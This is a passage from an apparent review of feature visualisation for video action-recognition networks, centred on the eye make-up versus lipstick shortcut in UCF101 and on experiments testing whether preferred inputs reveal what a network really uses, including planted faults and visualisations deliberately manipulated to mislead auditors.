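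As a remedy, Feichtenhofer and colleagues propose focused training on the critical difference that the network has failed to capture, here between the toothbrush and the shaver. They do not specify how to do this. One could show the network more clips of these two classes, enlarge the region around the hand and mouth so that the tool covers more pixels, or penalise confusion between this pair more heavily than other mistakes. These options may have different effects. Enlarging the region gives the network information that it might lack at normal resolution, whereas heavier penalties only increase the pressure to use the information it already has. The network might well then find another cue that separates the training clips, such as a bathroom mirror or a bare chest, and the error rate would fall without the network having learned anything about shavers.

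Neither version of the study reports trying the remedy, which would also have helped test the explanation. If extra training on the tools reduced the confusion between these two classes more than the same amount of extra training on random clips, that would be evidence that the missing detail caused the confusion.

### A missed difference and a shortcut

In the case of the toothbrush and the razor, the network seems to respond to what the two actions have in common and too little to what distinguishes them. Researchers routinely draw up a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often clips of each class receive each label. A large number in the cell for ShavingBeard clips labelled BrushingTeeth would reveal this kind of fault. Feichtenhofer and colleagues already knew which classes the network confused when they computed the preferred inputs, and they used those inputs to suggest why.

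A network that uses a shortcut tells classes apart by an incidental difference between them. The confusion matrix won't reveal the shortcut as long as that difference also holds in the test clips. The shortcut may even hide a problem by keeping the network from confusing two classes. If everyone in UCF101 brushed their teeth in a bathroom and shaved at a barber's, a network could separate the two classes perfectly by the room, and nobody would have had a reason to check whether it could recognise a razor.

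The cello and the violin lie somewhere between these cases. The angle of the instrument follows from how people play it, so it is a much better cue than the colour of the curtains. It would still fail for a cello played in an unusual position, or for a tilted camera. If the angle does explain the errors, the network's reliance on it showed up only because the UCF101 test clips happened to include a few exceptions. Without them, the network would have scored higher but had the same weakness.

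Researchers can therefore use errors to decide where to look for a missed difference, but a lack of errors is no reason to stop looking for shortcuts. The network classified over 90% of the clips correctly for both eye make-up and lipstick. Its success with two such similar classes made Feichtenhofer and colleagues curious enough to inspect the preferred inputs for each.

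## Eye make-up and lipstick told apart by whether the eyes move

A clip of someone applying eye make-up looks much like one of someone applying lipstick, since in both a face fills much of the frame while a hand moves a small applicator in front of it. Networks have confused actions with far less in common. Simonyan and Zisserman report that Hammering was the worst class for their 2014 two-stream network. The appearance stream mistook it for HeadMassage, possibly because both classes show a lot of faces, and the motion stream mistook it for BrushingTeeth, because a hand moves up and down in both.

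The visible difference between the two actions is also small. Both belong to the group of UCF101 classes in which a person handles an object. When Soomro and colleagues released the dataset, they tested a simple baseline that counts local patterns of shape and motion, and it classified only 38.5% of the clips in this group correctly. They blamed cluttered backgrounds and the informative motion usually being a small part of all the motion in such a clip.

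The eye make-up and lipstick classes look very alike, yet the network that Feichtenhofer and colleagues visualised classified over 90% of the clips correctly for both, apart from what they call obvious confusions with BrushingTeeth. The score would otherwise be ordinary for this design, whose best version averaged 92.5% over all 101 classes in Feichtenhofer and colleagues' 2016 tests.

The score also narrows the possible explanations. If a class has about 37 test clips, a score above 90% allows at most three errors. Each of the seven test recordings supplies at least four clips, so the network must have classified at least one clip from every recording correctly. It seems unlikely that a single accidental cue would lead to correct answers in all seven.

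### What the two preferred inputs show

Feichtenhofer and colleagues show a colour image and four flow sequences, one for each slowness weight, for both the eye make-up unit and the lipstick unit. They see facial features such as eyes in the inputs, along with the motion of applicators. To their surprise, moving eyes in the motion input excited the lipstick unit. They infer that the network seems to distinguish the classes, "at least in part", by whether the eyes move, since eyes tend to move when people apply lipstick and stay still when they apply eye make-up.

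The words "at least in part" matter because the network could also use a much better cue, the position of the applicator. The two streams join on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, which are 16 pixels apart in the input. If a face is 130 pixels tall, its eyes and mouth are roughly 45 pixels apart, or nearly three grid positions, which should be enough for later units to distinguish an applicator near the eyes from one near the mouth. The preferred inputs do not show whether the network relies mostly on eye movement or uses it only as a small supplement to the applicator's position.

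Feichtenhofer and colleagues write that the unit's response to moving eyes "presumably" comes from a peculiarity of the dataset, because UCF101 contains eye make-up clips in which the eyes appear static. They don't say how common such clips are. Eye movement would help the network tell the two classes apart only if still eyes were more common in the eye make-up clips than in the lipstick clips, and neither version of the study reports counting eye movements in the clips or altering them. The journal version repeats the finding in nearly the same words and adds no evidence. No later study appears to have checked this pair of classes.

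The abstract of the 2018 paper is worded less cautiously. One use it lists for visualisation is to reveal idiosyncrasies of the training data, and the paper's example is the make-up classes. But the pictures came from the network, and the idiosyncrasy in the data is inferred from them.

### How eye movement could become tied to lipstick

The inference is plausible because people have good reason to keep an eye still while eyeliner is being put on it, and often close it, whereas they can blink and look around while applying lipstick. If this explains the difference, it should also appear in make-up videos outside UCF101, which would make eye movement a better cue than wall colour.

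Relying on eye movement would still be a shortcut, because moving one's eyes is not part of applying lipstick. If a woman stares steadily into a mirror while she applies lipstick, her gaze would count as evidence for eye make-up. The cue would also fail for someone who keeps looking around between strokes of mascara.

The filming setup could strengthen the pattern or even create it. If many people in the lipstick videos used webcams, they would keep checking the screen, and if many people in the eye make-up videos were in salons, they would sit still for an artist. Eyes would then move more in the lipstick videos even if the actions themselves made no difference.

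Whether eyes are still is a motion cue, even though Feichtenhofer and colleagues call the eyes in the make-up clips "static". A single frame of an open eye looks the same whether the eye is moving or still. Training methods that suppress scenery and other static cues would therefore leave this shortcut in place.

Unlike eye movement, closed eyelids are visible in a single frame. If many of the eye make-up clips show a closed eye, the appearance stream could separate the classes without using movement. In the 2016 tests, an appearance stream of the same type alone correctly classified 82.6% of all clips in the first split, but Feichtenhofer and colleagues give no separate figures for the make-up classes. If the appearance stream alone distinguished those classes well, the network would have had little need for eye movement, although it might have learned to use it anyway.

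### Still eyes and the penalty on large values

The evidence is stronger for the lipstick unit than for the eye make-up unit. The penalty on large values pulls the flow towards zero everywhere, so movement remains in a preferred input only where it raises the unit's score. Movement at the eyes in the lipstick input is therefore evidence that the lipstick unit responds to eye movement.

We can infer much less from a lack of movement. The eyes will stay still if movement lowers the make-up unit's score. They will also stay still if movement doesn't affect the score, because the penalty then removes any movement left over from the initial noise. If movement raises the score slightly, the eyes will move slightly, perhaps too little for a viewer to notice.

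The table compares these cases with invented numbers. It assumes that a certain amount of eye movement raises the lipstick score by 1.

| Effect of eye movement on the eye make-up score | Eyes in the eye make-up unit's preferred input | Change in lipstick score minus eye make-up score |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.2 | Slight movement, perhaps too faint to see | +0.8 |
| None | Still | +1 |
| Lowers it by 1 | Still | +2 |

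In every row, eye movement favours lipstick over eye make-up, so this doubt does not undermine the inference. The rows differ in how strongly eye movement affects the choice and in what would happen to other videos. For example, a video of someone sitting motionless might receive a high eye make-up score, even with no brush in sight, if the make-up unit responds more strongly to still eyes, but stillness would not raise the score if the unit is unaffected by eye movement.

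One could separate these two cases by keeping the colour image of a face fixed and optimising the flow around the eyes to lower the eye make-up score rather than raise it, with the usual penalties. The penalties would still pull the flow towards zero, so eye movement would appear only if it lowered the score, which would mean that the unit responds more strongly to still eyes. If the eyes stayed still in this version too, their movement probably does not affect the unit.

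### How the display can hide or exaggerate eye movement

The inference would fail if eye movement raised the eye make-up and lipstick scores by about the same amount. We would then expect the eyes to move in both preferred inputs, but the way Feichtenhofer and colleagues display the flow could hide this. Each sequence has its own brightness scale, so how visible eye movement is depends on what else moves in that sequence.

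Suppose the eyes move 1 pixel per frame in both preferred inputs, while the applicator, the fastest thing in the picture, moves 2 pixels per frame in the lipstick input and 10 in the eye make-up input. The eyes move at half the applicator's speed in the lipstick input, where their movement is easy to see, but at only a tenth of its speed in the eye make-up input, where they may look still. A viewer would conclude that only the lipstick unit responds to moving eyes, although the eye movement is identical in both inputs.

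The scaling can also make weak movement look strong. Even if nothing in the lipstick input moved by more than a fifth of a pixel, the picture would still use its full range of brightness. Showing both classes on one scale, marked in pixels per frame, would remove this doubt without any new optimisation.

It would also help to compare the flow with the values the network normally receives. For the 2016 network, Feichtenhofer and colleagues stored the flow as compressed images and cut off displacements above 20 pixels. If the stored values ran evenly from −20 to 20 over the usual 256 levels of brightness, one level would equal about 0.16 pixels. Eye movements much smaller than that would be lost in storage, so a preferred input with such tiny movements would not match anything in the training clips.

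### Eyes that move because the head or the camera moves

The flow at the eyes also changes when someone leans towards a mirror or turns the camera, even if their eyes stay still in their sockets.

Subtracting the average displacement removes part of this movement. In Simonyan and Zisserman's tests, it raised the motion stream's accuracy on the first split from 79.9% to 81.0%. Feichtenhofer and colleagues probably subtracted the average too, since they trained their streams in the same way and none of the changes they list concerns this step.

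Subtracting the average motion cancels a uniform pan of the camera, but not the movement of a head. Suppose a head covers 40% of the frame and moves 5 pixels to the right in front of a still background. The average motion is 2 pixels to the right, so after subtraction the head moves 3 pixels to the right and the background moves 2 pixels to the left. The eyes still move, along with the nose and cheeks. People might well hold their heads still for eyeliner and move more freely while applying lipstick, and the network could learn to use this difference without responding to eye movement specifically.

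Head movement would also be a shortcut, but testing for it would require different videos. Freezing only the eyes in a lipstick clip would have little effect on a network that relies on the movement of the whole head, so researchers might wrongly conclude that the network had learned the action properly.

The preferred flow gives some hints about whether the head or only the eyes are moving. If the head moves, the whole face should move in one direction, whereas a glance or a blink should affect only two small patches. The smoothness penalty blurs this distinction. Feichtenhofer and colleagues mention only the eyes and do not describe the flow elsewhere on the face.

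Comparing the four slowness weights could also help show whether the eyes themselves or the whole head is moving. A blink reverses the flow within a fraction of a second, which a high slowness weight penalises far more than steady head movement. If the eyes move mainly at a weight of 0, that would suggest blinking or darting glances. If they move in one direction at a weight of 10, head movement would be more likely. Neither version of the study describes how the eye movement changes between the settings.

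Blinks would be an unreliable cue for this network. One stack of ten flow maps covers about 0.4 seconds at UCF101's 25 frames per second, so if a person blinks every four seconds, only about one stack in ten will include the start of a blink. During training, the fused network combined five stacks that together covered at most 50 frames, or two seconds, so often none of them would have included a blink. Frequent glances, or a head that keeps swaying, would appear in many more of these samples.

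### Maximising the difference between the two scores

Feichtenhofer and colleagues maximised each class score separately, so the lipstick picture may show features that lipstick shares with eye make-up. The toothbrush and razor pictures may have the same problem, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey of feature visualisation. Their example is the hartebeest and the impala, two antelopes that look alike. An image synthesised to excite an image classifier's hartebeest unit is likely to excite its impala unit too, perhaps even more strongly, so the image need not contain what is unique to a hartebeest.

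Moving eyes may likewise raise the scores of many classes that show a face, including eye make-up. To find out what favours lipstick over eye make-up in particular, one could maximise

a_L(x) − a_M(x) − penalties

where a_L(x) is the lipstick score for the input x and a_M(x) is the eye make-up score. The penalties would stay the same as before.

The last layer of the network computes each score as a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. If f(x) is the list of those activations, w_L and w_M are the two lists of weights, and b_L and b_M are two constants, then

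a_L(x) − a_M(x) = (w_L − w_M) · f(x) + b_L − b_M

An activation with the same weight for both classes does not affect the difference between their scores. If a unit in the earlier layer responds to faces and adds 5 to both scores, that unit does not lead the program to produce a face. If another unit responds to an applicator at the mouth, and adds 2 to the lipstick score while taking 1 from the eye make-up score, it adds 3 to the difference.

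If the eyes still moved in the resulting flow and little else stood out, that would be good evidence that the network relies heavily on eye movement to separate these classes. If the flow mainly showed an applicator at the mouth, eye movement would be a minor cue at most. If the eyes no longer moved, the original picture probably showed something common to lipstick and eye make-up, and the published explanation would be wrong. These conclusions would all require the common scale described above, since the display could exaggerate faint movements in this picture too.

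Nguyen and colleagues recommend a related remedy, which is to maximise the logarithm of a class's softmax share. The softmax function takes the exponential of each class's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive shares that add up to 1. Maximising the logarithm of the lipstick share raises the lipstick score and lowers the others in proportion to their current shares. If lipstick has a share of 0.6, eye make-up 0.3 and all other classes together 0.1, three quarters of the downward pressure falls on eye make-up. With only two classes, the share depends only on the difference between their scores.

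The program can increase the simple difference by greatly lowering the eye make-up score without raising the lipstick score, and may end up with an input that looks like neither action. The softmax version partly avoids this problem. One could also prevent it by starting from the flow of a real lipstick clip, keeping the clip's colour frames fixed, and letting the program make only small changes to the flow. The result would depend on the clip, so one would have to repeat this with clips from many recordings.

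### Measuring eye movement in the clips

Establishing that the eyes move more in UCF101's lipstick clips would require measuring their movement, because none of these visualisations can show it. A program could find the eyes in each frame, compute the average flow around them, and subtract the flow at the bridge of the nose and the cheeks. The result would mostly reflect the eyes' own movement, while the subtracted flow would show how much the head and camera moved. Comparing both quantities between the two classes would indicate whether the classes differ in eye movement, in head and camera movement, or in neither.

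Researchers should average the measurements within each source video, because its clips are not independent evidence. That leaves about eighteen training recordings per class. If a simple threshold on eye movement correctly classified sixteen of the eighteen recordings in each class, the cue would be strong enough for a network to learn. If the two classes overlapped almost completely, the network could hardly have learned to rely on eye movement from this dataset, whatever its preferred inputs seem to show.

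Compression and the clips' low resolution (320 by 240 pixels) would add noise. Some lipstick clips may be close-ups of the mouth with no eyes in view, and the network must use a different cue for those. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a unit can respond strongly to several different kinds of input, yet optimisation from different random starting points often produces similar pictures. The lipstick unit could therefore respond just as strongly to lips filling the frame, even if the input optimised for it shows a whole face with moving eyes.

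Researchers could rank real lipstick clips by the lipstick unit's score and check whether the eyes move more in the highest-scoring clips. All of these clips show someone applying lipstick, so the action itself is less likely to explain the differences in score. Researchers could also check whether the eye make-up clips with the most eye movement get unusually high lipstick scores.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the common practice of looking at the nine examples that activate a unit most. In UCF101, nine clips could come from just two recordings, and eye movement in only two people would be weak evidence that the unit responds to it. Taking only the highest-scoring clip from each recording would avoid this. A ranking still can't separate eye movement from everything that tends to accompany it, such as a self-filmed video or a moving head. The decisive test is to edit the eyes in real clips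 and leave the rest of each video unchanged.

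## Experiments on whether feature visualisations can be trusted

Settling the make-up case would take a lot of work, because it would mean editing the eyes in many real clips. It therefore matters how often a preferred input shows a cue that the network really uses. The main experiments on this question used image classifiers. Researchers have asked people to predict a unit's response from its preferred images, compared how a network processes those images with how it processes photographs, and planted faults in networks to test whether people could find them.

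### How well people predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people reference images for one feature map of an ImageNet classifier. A feature map is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions. Nine of the reference images activated the feature map strongly, and nine activated it as little as possible. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with a widely used method from Olah and colleagues (2017).

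The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images they did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, and experts on these networks did not do significantly better than laypeople.

Preferred images therefore contain information about a unit, though less than photographs do. The test images were also photographs, which could be seen as giving the photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to account for a network's behaviour on real inputs, which seems right.

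But their task doesn't test whether synthetic images can separate cues that occur together in real clips, which is the main reason to use them to find shortcuts. A person could correctly predict that a lipstick clip will score highly without knowing whether the score depends on the lips, the applicator or the eyes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does separate such cues. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. For example, if a unit responds to a dog's eye but not the rest of its face, a good visualisation should help people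 choose the copy with the eye uncovered.

Fifty people recruited online took part in each version of the experiment. Those who saw synthetic images and those who saw photographs were both right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

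This result counts against the claim that synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's response. However, the squares were all the same size, so they could not always cover one cue without also covering its neighbour. Accuracy also varied a lot between units, and people did very well on a few of them. All of these were hidden units, whereas someone inspecting a class unit at least knows the class name.

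The task would be easy to adapt to video by freezing patches instead of covering them, then asking people which of two frozen patches lowers the lipstick score more. I would not assume that people would do better than they do with photographs, since few have practice reading maps of displacement.

### Networks altered to produce misleading pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered an image classifier so that its visualisations changed completely while its predictions hardly changed.

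Suppose that one unit responds to feathers and another to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The two are easy to tell apart because activation maximisation starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. They then added a unit that receives both signals. When the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the donut signal, so the new unit responds to feathers. When the input is synthetic, it blocks the feather signal, so visualising the new unit produces an image of a donut.

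They could give every class unit the picture that belonged to another class, all at the same time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's preferred image show any pattern, including the Mona Lisa.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a version that needs no classifier. Preferred images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the added components stay at zero for photographs and become active only at higher activations. In one layer of a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, all 512 units then had nearly identical preferred images, and the network's accuracy did not change. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes another way to alter a network so that a unit's visualisation moves towards a chosen target, such as a Dalmatian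 for the "wolf spider" unit, with little effect on the rest of the network's behaviour.

These manipulations matter most to an outside auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this scenario may rarely be plausible, and they meant the manipulations as proof that a network's visualisations need not reflect its behaviour on photographs. Nobody had a reason to disguise a network trained on UCF101.

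The version without a classifier nevertheless points to a weakness that also exists in networks that nobody has manipulated. If a preferred input activates the lipstick unit one and a half times as strongly as the best real clip does, the picture partly reflects the unit's behaviour at activation levels that real clips never reach.

### How unaltered networks process preferred images

Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked an ordinary network, Inception-V1. If the preferred image for "airplane" shows the features the network detects in real airplanes, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as a photograph of an airplane. For each layer, they measured how similar two inputs were in which units they activated more and which less. They rescaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs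 of different classes.

The similarity between preferred images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, meaning that these layers processed a preferred image of a cat no more like a photograph of a cat than like a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference is harmless. A preferred image may have strange colours and textures and still show the right object. But they argue that the similarity should already be high in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. They add that even similar activations near the end of the network may have arisen along different paths.

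This check is more relevant to the make-up case than the tests with hidden units because it concerns class units. If the same thing happens in a video network, the moving patches in the lipstick input might excite the lipstick unit through intermediate units that real moving eyes hardly activate. One could test this by running the preferred input and real lipstick clips through the two-stream network and comparing their activations layer by layer. Each stream would need a separate comparison because the motion stream's inputs have different statistics and Feichtenhofer and colleagues penalised them more heavily for roughness. Their method also differs from the one that Geirhos and colleagues checked, so it might do better or worse.

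From these results, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use feature visualisation to explore and not to confirm. This is also the best defence of the method, because a picture used only to suggest a hypothesis can be wrong quite often and still be useful. Suppose that only one in five suspicions raised by preferred inputs is correct. A researcher who publishes them all as findings will be wrong four times out of five, but one who first tests each suspicion on edited videos will find one shortcut for every five experiments. That may be worth the effort if nobody would otherwise have thought of that cue.

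Geirhos and colleagues also recommend looking at real examples alongside feature visualisations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) did so for six concepts, including pool tables and horses, and found the visualisations consistent with the real images that best represented each concept. Such agreement is reassuring about the general subject of a visualisation, but it doesn't help decide between two cues that occur together in the real examples.

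### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

A better optimiser or regulariser might repair some of these faults, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method based on maximisation. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for the input x. The proof assumes a perfect visualisation that gives the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, x_max and x_min, and their activations, f_max and f_min. It concerns how well one can predict f(x) for some other input from this information.

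One can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, and will never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min)/2

According to the theorem, for any rule there is a function with exactly the same maximum and minimum on which the rule's largest error is at least this big. This holds even if we know that the function is a neural network trained in the usual way.

For example, suppose a lipstick unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and its preferred input shows a face with moving eyes. For a real clip in which the eyes stay still, one network might give 0.95 and another 0.05, although both have the same preferred input. Someone who sees only that input cannot tell which network they have. A related theorem shows that they cannot even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

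The guarantee is possible with much stronger knowledge. For instance, if we know that the activation changes only slowly as the input changes, we can at least tell which end of its range it is closer to. But such limits on the rate of change are hard to rely on for a deep network.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't establish how often real networks come close to it. The participants who predicted responses with 82% accuracy obviously learned something from the pictures, though they had to choose between photographs from opposite extremes. I think the main lesson of the theorem is that a visualisation may not show how a network responds to inputs far from the preferred one. The moving eyes show that movement raises the lipstick score for inputs close to the preferred one, because the penalties would have removed movement that didn't help. A real clip of a woman in front of a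 mirror may be very far from that input, and the effect of movement in such a clip could be smaller, absent or reversed.

### Finding faults that researchers had planted

A false suspicion wastes one experiment, but a shortcut that the feature visualisation doesn't show may never be found. To measure how often visualisations omit a shortcut, researchers need networks with known faults.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve faults in a ResNet-50, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects in photographs. For one of the object triggers, they relabelled some training photographs that contained a fork as "cicada", an insect.

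The fork resembles a dataset bias. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one in 1,500 of all the photographs for each object of this kind. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar in size, roughly two in five photographs labelled "cicada" then contained a fork. The network still learned the link only partly, and labelled 30.8% of photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

They then used nine methods to synthesise images that would reveal the triggers. For each method, a separate group of 100 people looked at the results and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method enabled people to find the trigger more than half the time on average. None worked well for the styles, which lowered the averages.

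Visualising the class unit was among the best of the nine methods when a small auxiliary network produced each pixel's colour from its position, but among the worst when the program built the image from overlapping waves, as in the method of Olah and colleagues. Images of this second kind had helped people predict the responses of hidden units, so success in that task doesn't guarantee success in finding a fault. Feichtenhofer and colleagues used neither representation, so we can't infer a success rate for their pictures from this experiment.

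A real shortcut could be harder to find than a planted one. A fork looks out of place in a picture of an insect, but eyes are expected in a picture of someone applying lipstick, and so is a piano in "playing piano". A researcher looking for a real shortcut also has no list of eight options that includes the correct answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted links tend to be unusually strong. However, a shortcut in UCF101 may be present in nearly all the clips of a class, which could make it more prominent in the preferred input than the fork was.

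Combining all nine methods gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin. Visualising the ten hidden units that contributed most to a class helped less than visualising the class unit. These findings support starting with class units, as in the make-up case, and then using several methods to produce each unit's preferred input.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) used a program instead of people to judge visualisations. They trained networks on photographs, some or all of which had the number of the correct class printed in a corner. The program then compared visualisations of these networks with those of twelve normal ones. The only feature visualisation method tested, called caricatures, starts from a real photograph and synthesises an image that exaggerates a layer's response to it. Using caricatures, the program flagged only one of the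 four networks trained with printed numbers, whereas it flagged all four using an attribution method called integrated gradients. Caricatures did enable it to flag all six networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data.

This is only weak evidence against preferred inputs. The caricatures came from ordinary test photographs, which had no printed number to exaggerate, whereas the preferred input of a class unit might well have contained one.

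### Cues that the user does not suspect

The make-up case was interesting because nobody had set out to look for eye movement. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), examines whether explanations can reveal such unsuspected cues. The paper does not test feature visualisation, but its results are a useful comparison.

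The researchers added a cue to the training images of one class, for example a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the class trained with the cue. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

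Attribution maps generally highlighted the tag when it was present and the faulty network used it, but they also tended to highlight it for normal networks that did not use it. The maps would therefore have seemed to support a viewer's suspicion that a network used the tag, whether or not it did.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The unwarned participants did not clearly reject faulty networks with any of the three explanation methods, and their median rating was 3. Among the warned participants, only those who used concept activation rejected the faulty networks, with a median rating of 2. Concept activation measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names,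 so the user has to think of a cue before testing for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown and concludes, more hopefully, that some of these methods may be effective.

Activation maximisation has the advantage of requiring neither a named concept nor an image that contains the cue. The moving eyes that surprised Feichtenhofer and colleagues are an example of a picture suggesting something new. But one unconfirmed example does not show how often this works, and a viewer still has to notice the cue and find it odd.

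Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that use shortcuts. They deliberately made the conditions difficult, with little data, a very strong link between the shortcut and the class, and the same link in the data used for choosing settings. The methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method creates slightly altered images that change the network's decision and adds them to the training data.

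Most of the methods require labels showing which training images contain the cue. Without these labels, researchers can use SpRAy, a program that clusters attribution maps in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one strategy of the network. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly when the cues were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. They also found that having so few exceptions made choosing between models unreliable. They mention activation maximisation as a way to see what a network associates with a class, but did not include it in their comparison.

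UCF101 would present the same difficulty. If the eyes move in sixteen of the eighteen training recordings for lipstick, only two recordings break the pattern. A researcher who set aside one of those two to choose between corrected networks would have only the other to train on, and a single unusual recording could decide the outcome.

### More realistic pictures and repeated runs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) try to make preferred images easier to understand. They record how strongly a set of real images activates the features in several layers, then synthesise an image with a similar distribution of activations, rather than one that maximises a unit's activation. This discourages the repeated patterns and odd colours that strongly activate a unit but rarely occur in photographs. They report that the resulting images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods,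 including in a study with human viewers.

However, this approach has a serious drawback for finding dataset bias. When Görgün and colleagues visualise a class unit, they use random images from that class as references. If the eyes move in most lipstick clips, a video version of the method would tend to show moving eyes even if the lipstick unit did not respond to them. Görgün and colleagues can reduce this problem by giving more weight to features that are relevant to the unit, but the picture then depends on the attribution method used to estimate relevance.

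Measuring the quality of a picture leads to a similar problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes several scores for comparing visualisation methods and warns that none is sufficient alone. One score is higher for pictures that resemble real images of the class. If a diving classifier relied only on the pool, a faithful picture would show water without a diver, and would presumably score worse than one with a diver.

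Testing the method where the correct answer is known can help. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a model of brain responses trained on 64-frame clips. One target was the fusiform face area, a brain region known for its response to faces, and the method produced face-like pictures. But the pictures varied from run to run, and the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like.

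The paper recommends looking at several runs and choosing representative pictures. This is reasonable when researchers know that the region responds to faces, but with a class unit it lets them pick the picture that best fits their expectations. Researchers looking for shortcuts would do better to publish every run and have people who don't know the class count how many show the suspected cue. Moving eyes in nine out of ten lipstick inputs would be a much better reason to start editing videos than moving eyes in one.

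## Visualising 3D convolutional networks and video transformers

A two-stream network takes colour and movement as separate inputs, so the moving eyes in the lipstick class's preferred input were easy to recognise as a motion cue. Many later classifiers take only colour frames. A 3D convolutional network applies small filters, called kernels, each covering a patch of the image over several successive frames. A video transformer cuts the video into small blocks, and its attention layers combine information from blocks that may be far apart in the frame or in time. In both designs, a single unit can respond to a mixture of appearance and movement.

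### Movement without a flow input

For a 3D convolutional network or video transformer, activation maximisation produces one colour video, and a viewer has to infer the movement from the changing colours. If the pixels around an eye get darker from one frame to the next, the eye may have moved or closed, or the class unit may simply respond to flicker. With a two-stream network, one can keep the colour image fixed and optimise only the flow, but in a single colour video any change to the movement also changes the colours.

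The slowness weight would also affect colour video differently. It left steady movement in a flow sequence unpenalised, but it would penalise steady movement in a colour video when that movement changes pixel values. For example, if stripes one pixel wide alternate between 0 and 20 and drift sideways by one pixel per frame, every pixel changes by 20 at each step. At a slowness weight of 10, each pixel then adds 10 × 20² = 4,000 to the penalty per step, whereas stationary stripes would add nothing. A high weight would therefore tend to remove movement from the picture, along with any sign of a motion shortcut, while a low weight leaves room for flicker.

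### How LEAPS uses a real video as a guide

In *Leaping Into Memories*, Stergiou and Deligiannis (2023) guide the optimisation with a real clip of the class. They compare their method, LEAPS, to priming in psychology, where seeing one thing makes related memories easier to recall.

The program first runs this clip, the stimulus video, through the network. At each layer, it averages the activation of every channel, or feature map, over the whole clip. It then fills a new eight-frame video with random noise and changes it in 2,000 steps to minimise

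L_class(x, y) + L_prime(x, v) + r [R_coh(x) + R_feat(x)]

Here x is the new video, y the target class and v the stimulus video. L_class is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network confidently assigns x to class y. The number r sets the strength of the two regularisers. The priming loss is

L_prime(x, v) = (1/N) Σ λ_l d(m_l(x), m_l(v))

where the sum runs over the N layers, m_l is the list of channel averages at layer l, and d measures how much two such lists differ. The weight λ_l is largest at the first layer, where it lies between 0.625 and 1 depending on the network, and falls to between 0.1 and 0.3 at the last.

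The regulariser R_coh encourages continuity by penalising differences between the network's last-layer responses to consecutive frames. It also pushes the responses to other pairs of frames apart, up to a fixed margin. When Stergiou and Deligiannis applied it at every layer, the videos hardly moved.

R_feat uses a second trained network, the verifier. Some networks store the average and variance of each channel during training, and R_feat penalises a video whose statistics in the verifier differ from the stored ones. Its purpose is to add variety, since one stimulus video shows only some of the features a class can have.

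### Sixteen networks and three measures of quality

Stergiou and Deligiannis inverted sixteen networks trained on Kinetics-400, synthesising videos from what each network had learned. The seven convolutional networks were 3D, (2+1)D and CSN versions of ResNet-50, and four sizes of X3D. The nine attention-based ones were TimeSformer, three sizes of Video Swin, two of MViTv2, rev-MViT, and two of UniFormerV2.

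They measured how often the inverted network and the verifier, a small X3D, assigned a synthesised video to the target class. The table gives these results as percentages. They also computed the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier's predictions are confident for each video and cover many classes across the set. For comparison, they adapted activation maximisation to networks that take raw frames as input.

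| Network | Activation maximisation (network / verifier) | Priming without regularisers | Full LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | 41.4 / 5.8 | 67.9 / 53.1 | 86.7 / 68.5 |
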